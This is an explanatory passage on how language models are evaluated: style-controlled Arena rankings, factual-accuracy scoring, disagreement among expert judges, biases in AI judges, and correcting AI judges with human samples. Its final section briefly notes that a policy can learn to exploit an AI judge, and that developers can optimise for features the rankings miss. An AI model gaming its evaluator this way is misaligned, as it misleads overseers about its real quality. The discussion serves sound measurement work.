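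### Adjusting votes for style

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a statistical correction called *style control*. It adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style)

The regression estimates γ, the effect of style, along with the strength of every model. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of both answers. A 20-token difference therefore becomes 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

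After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone. This version lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4 model and raised that of Claude 3.7. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone.

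Style control can remove too much or too little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for length can also hide real quality, and note that they analysed existing votes instead of running an experiment. Developers can still optimise any feature the method doesn't include. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added corrections for two more biases that had appeared in a new kind of comparison, one of them a preference for the answer on the left.

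### Public rankings in 2026

Arena (2026) still lets developers test several versions of a model before release and shares conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This reduces the effect of lucky scores but leaves developers free to optimise for voters' tastes.

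In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which counts for 25% by default. AI agents check individual claims by searching the web, and had checked more than 2 million by then. They judged about 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations to be true.

Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points as accuracy was given more weight. This is strong evidence that votes alone miss much of what matters, though the checking agents can make mistakes too. The accuracy score also doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, and it doesn't penalise a model for making no checkable claims. This is one reason Arena still combines the score with votes.

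Arena has also started ranking agents by what happens during their work, using signals such as users' corrections. These measures can be flawed too. One originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the measure in September 2026.

### When experts disagree

Using experts instead of the public doesn't guarantee that judges will agree. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers, from PhD students to faculty members, compared research ideas written by language models. When two or more of them judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. The paper reports that its final ranking still stayed stable when the group of judges changed. With more than 6,000 votes, many individual disagreements would cancel out, as the lawyers' did in *JudgmentBench*.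 But a stable ranking could also reflect a bias that most experts share.

Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts decided whether answers to scientific questions contained particular claims. Their agreement was 0.75 for questions about sepsis but only 0.20 for immunology, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about whether an answer had stated a claim at all. A developer who used one expert per answer could therefore get fairly dependable results for sepsis but nearly arbitrary ones for immunology.

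### AI judges as a cheap substitute

Automatic evaluation can become less informative as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found this with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. AI judges are far more capable than ROUGE, but they also need to be checked regularly against human judgements of the newest model's answers.

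In the Redpine study, AI judges agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. On a second measure, where 0 is chance agreement, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.59 with an expert on average, while two experts scored 0.48 with each other. According to the paper, this doesn't make the judge better than the experts. A judge that gives the most typical verdict can agree well with each member of a divided panel, even if that verdict is wrong.

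An AI judge's apparent accuracy also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares the same AI judges' scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and, separately, from five crowdworkers. The experts saw each other's first scores before rating again, so any difference between the panels may partly reflect this procedure rather than expertise.

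An AI judge can also favour some models over others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a judge gave answers produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and those produced with Claude models 3.56. Human raters who didn't know which model had been used gave them 3.52 and 3.40. The judge scored both groups higher than the humans did. An equal increase would have left the gap between them unchanged, but the GPT models' scores rose more, which more than doubled their lead from 0.12 to 0.29.

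Arena now uses a reward model as a judge to estimate a new model's score before people have voted. In a test on models released after the judge's training data ended in April 2026, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language models did. The judge is therefore a good substitute for votes from the same public, but not a good way to find mistakes that the public misses.

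The high correlation may not last if developers optimise against these scores. Arena suggests using them to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool, which is again best-of-*n* sampling with a learned reward.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human verdicts

A developer can have an AI judge rate most answers and ask experts to check a random sample, a method known as *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 1,000 answers about leases. A housing lawyer then checks 100 other answers that the judge has also rated. The lawyer rejects 17 that the judge approved, and approves 2 that it rejected. The judge's approval rate is therefore 15 points too high, and the corrected rate is 65%.

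The margin of error is about 8.5 points, hardly better than the 9 points from the lawyer's verdicts alone. A more accurate judge would reduce it much more. If the judge's only mistakes were 5 undeserved approvals, the corrected rate would be 75%, with a margin of about 5 points. The method removes the judge's average bias relative to the lawyer, but it can't correct the lawyer's mistakes. The sample must also come from the current policy, because the old correction will be too small if the policy has since learned to exploit the judge.

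The Redpine study used this method to compare two sets of answers. Its AI judge's scores showed one set covering 10 percentage points more of the expected claims across all 179 questions. The expert labels showed a gain of 24.9 points on 22 questions for which every expert had labelled both answers, but the judge's scores also showed an unusually large gain on those questions, 29.9 points. After combining the expert labels with the judge's scores and adjusting for how the questions had been selected, the researchers estimated a gain of 15.5 points. The 95% interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so the expert labels supported an improvement but were too few to rule out no gain.
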